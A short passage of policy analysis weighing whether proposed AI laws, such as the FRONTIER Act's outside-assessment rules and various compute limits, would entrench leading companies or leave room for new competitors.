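Laws raise a different suspicion, that the leading companies want rules only they can afford to follow. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* applies this objection to the FRONTIER Act, parts of which OpenAI's lobbyists support. If only a few organisations qualify as assessors, a long wait for an assessment could keep a new competitor out as effectively as a ban. The bill would partly address this by requiring continuous outside assessment only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development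 over three years, and by having a government office review the market for assessors every year.

The proposed compute limits differ in how they would treat newcomers. Calero's tax starts only above a certain amount of compute, so a small laboratory would pay nothing. The AI Futures Project would require only frontier companies to use at least 70% of their compute for customers. A laboratory with no customers could not meet that minimum, so a newcomer would have to find customers for most of its compute at about the time it caught up with the leaders.
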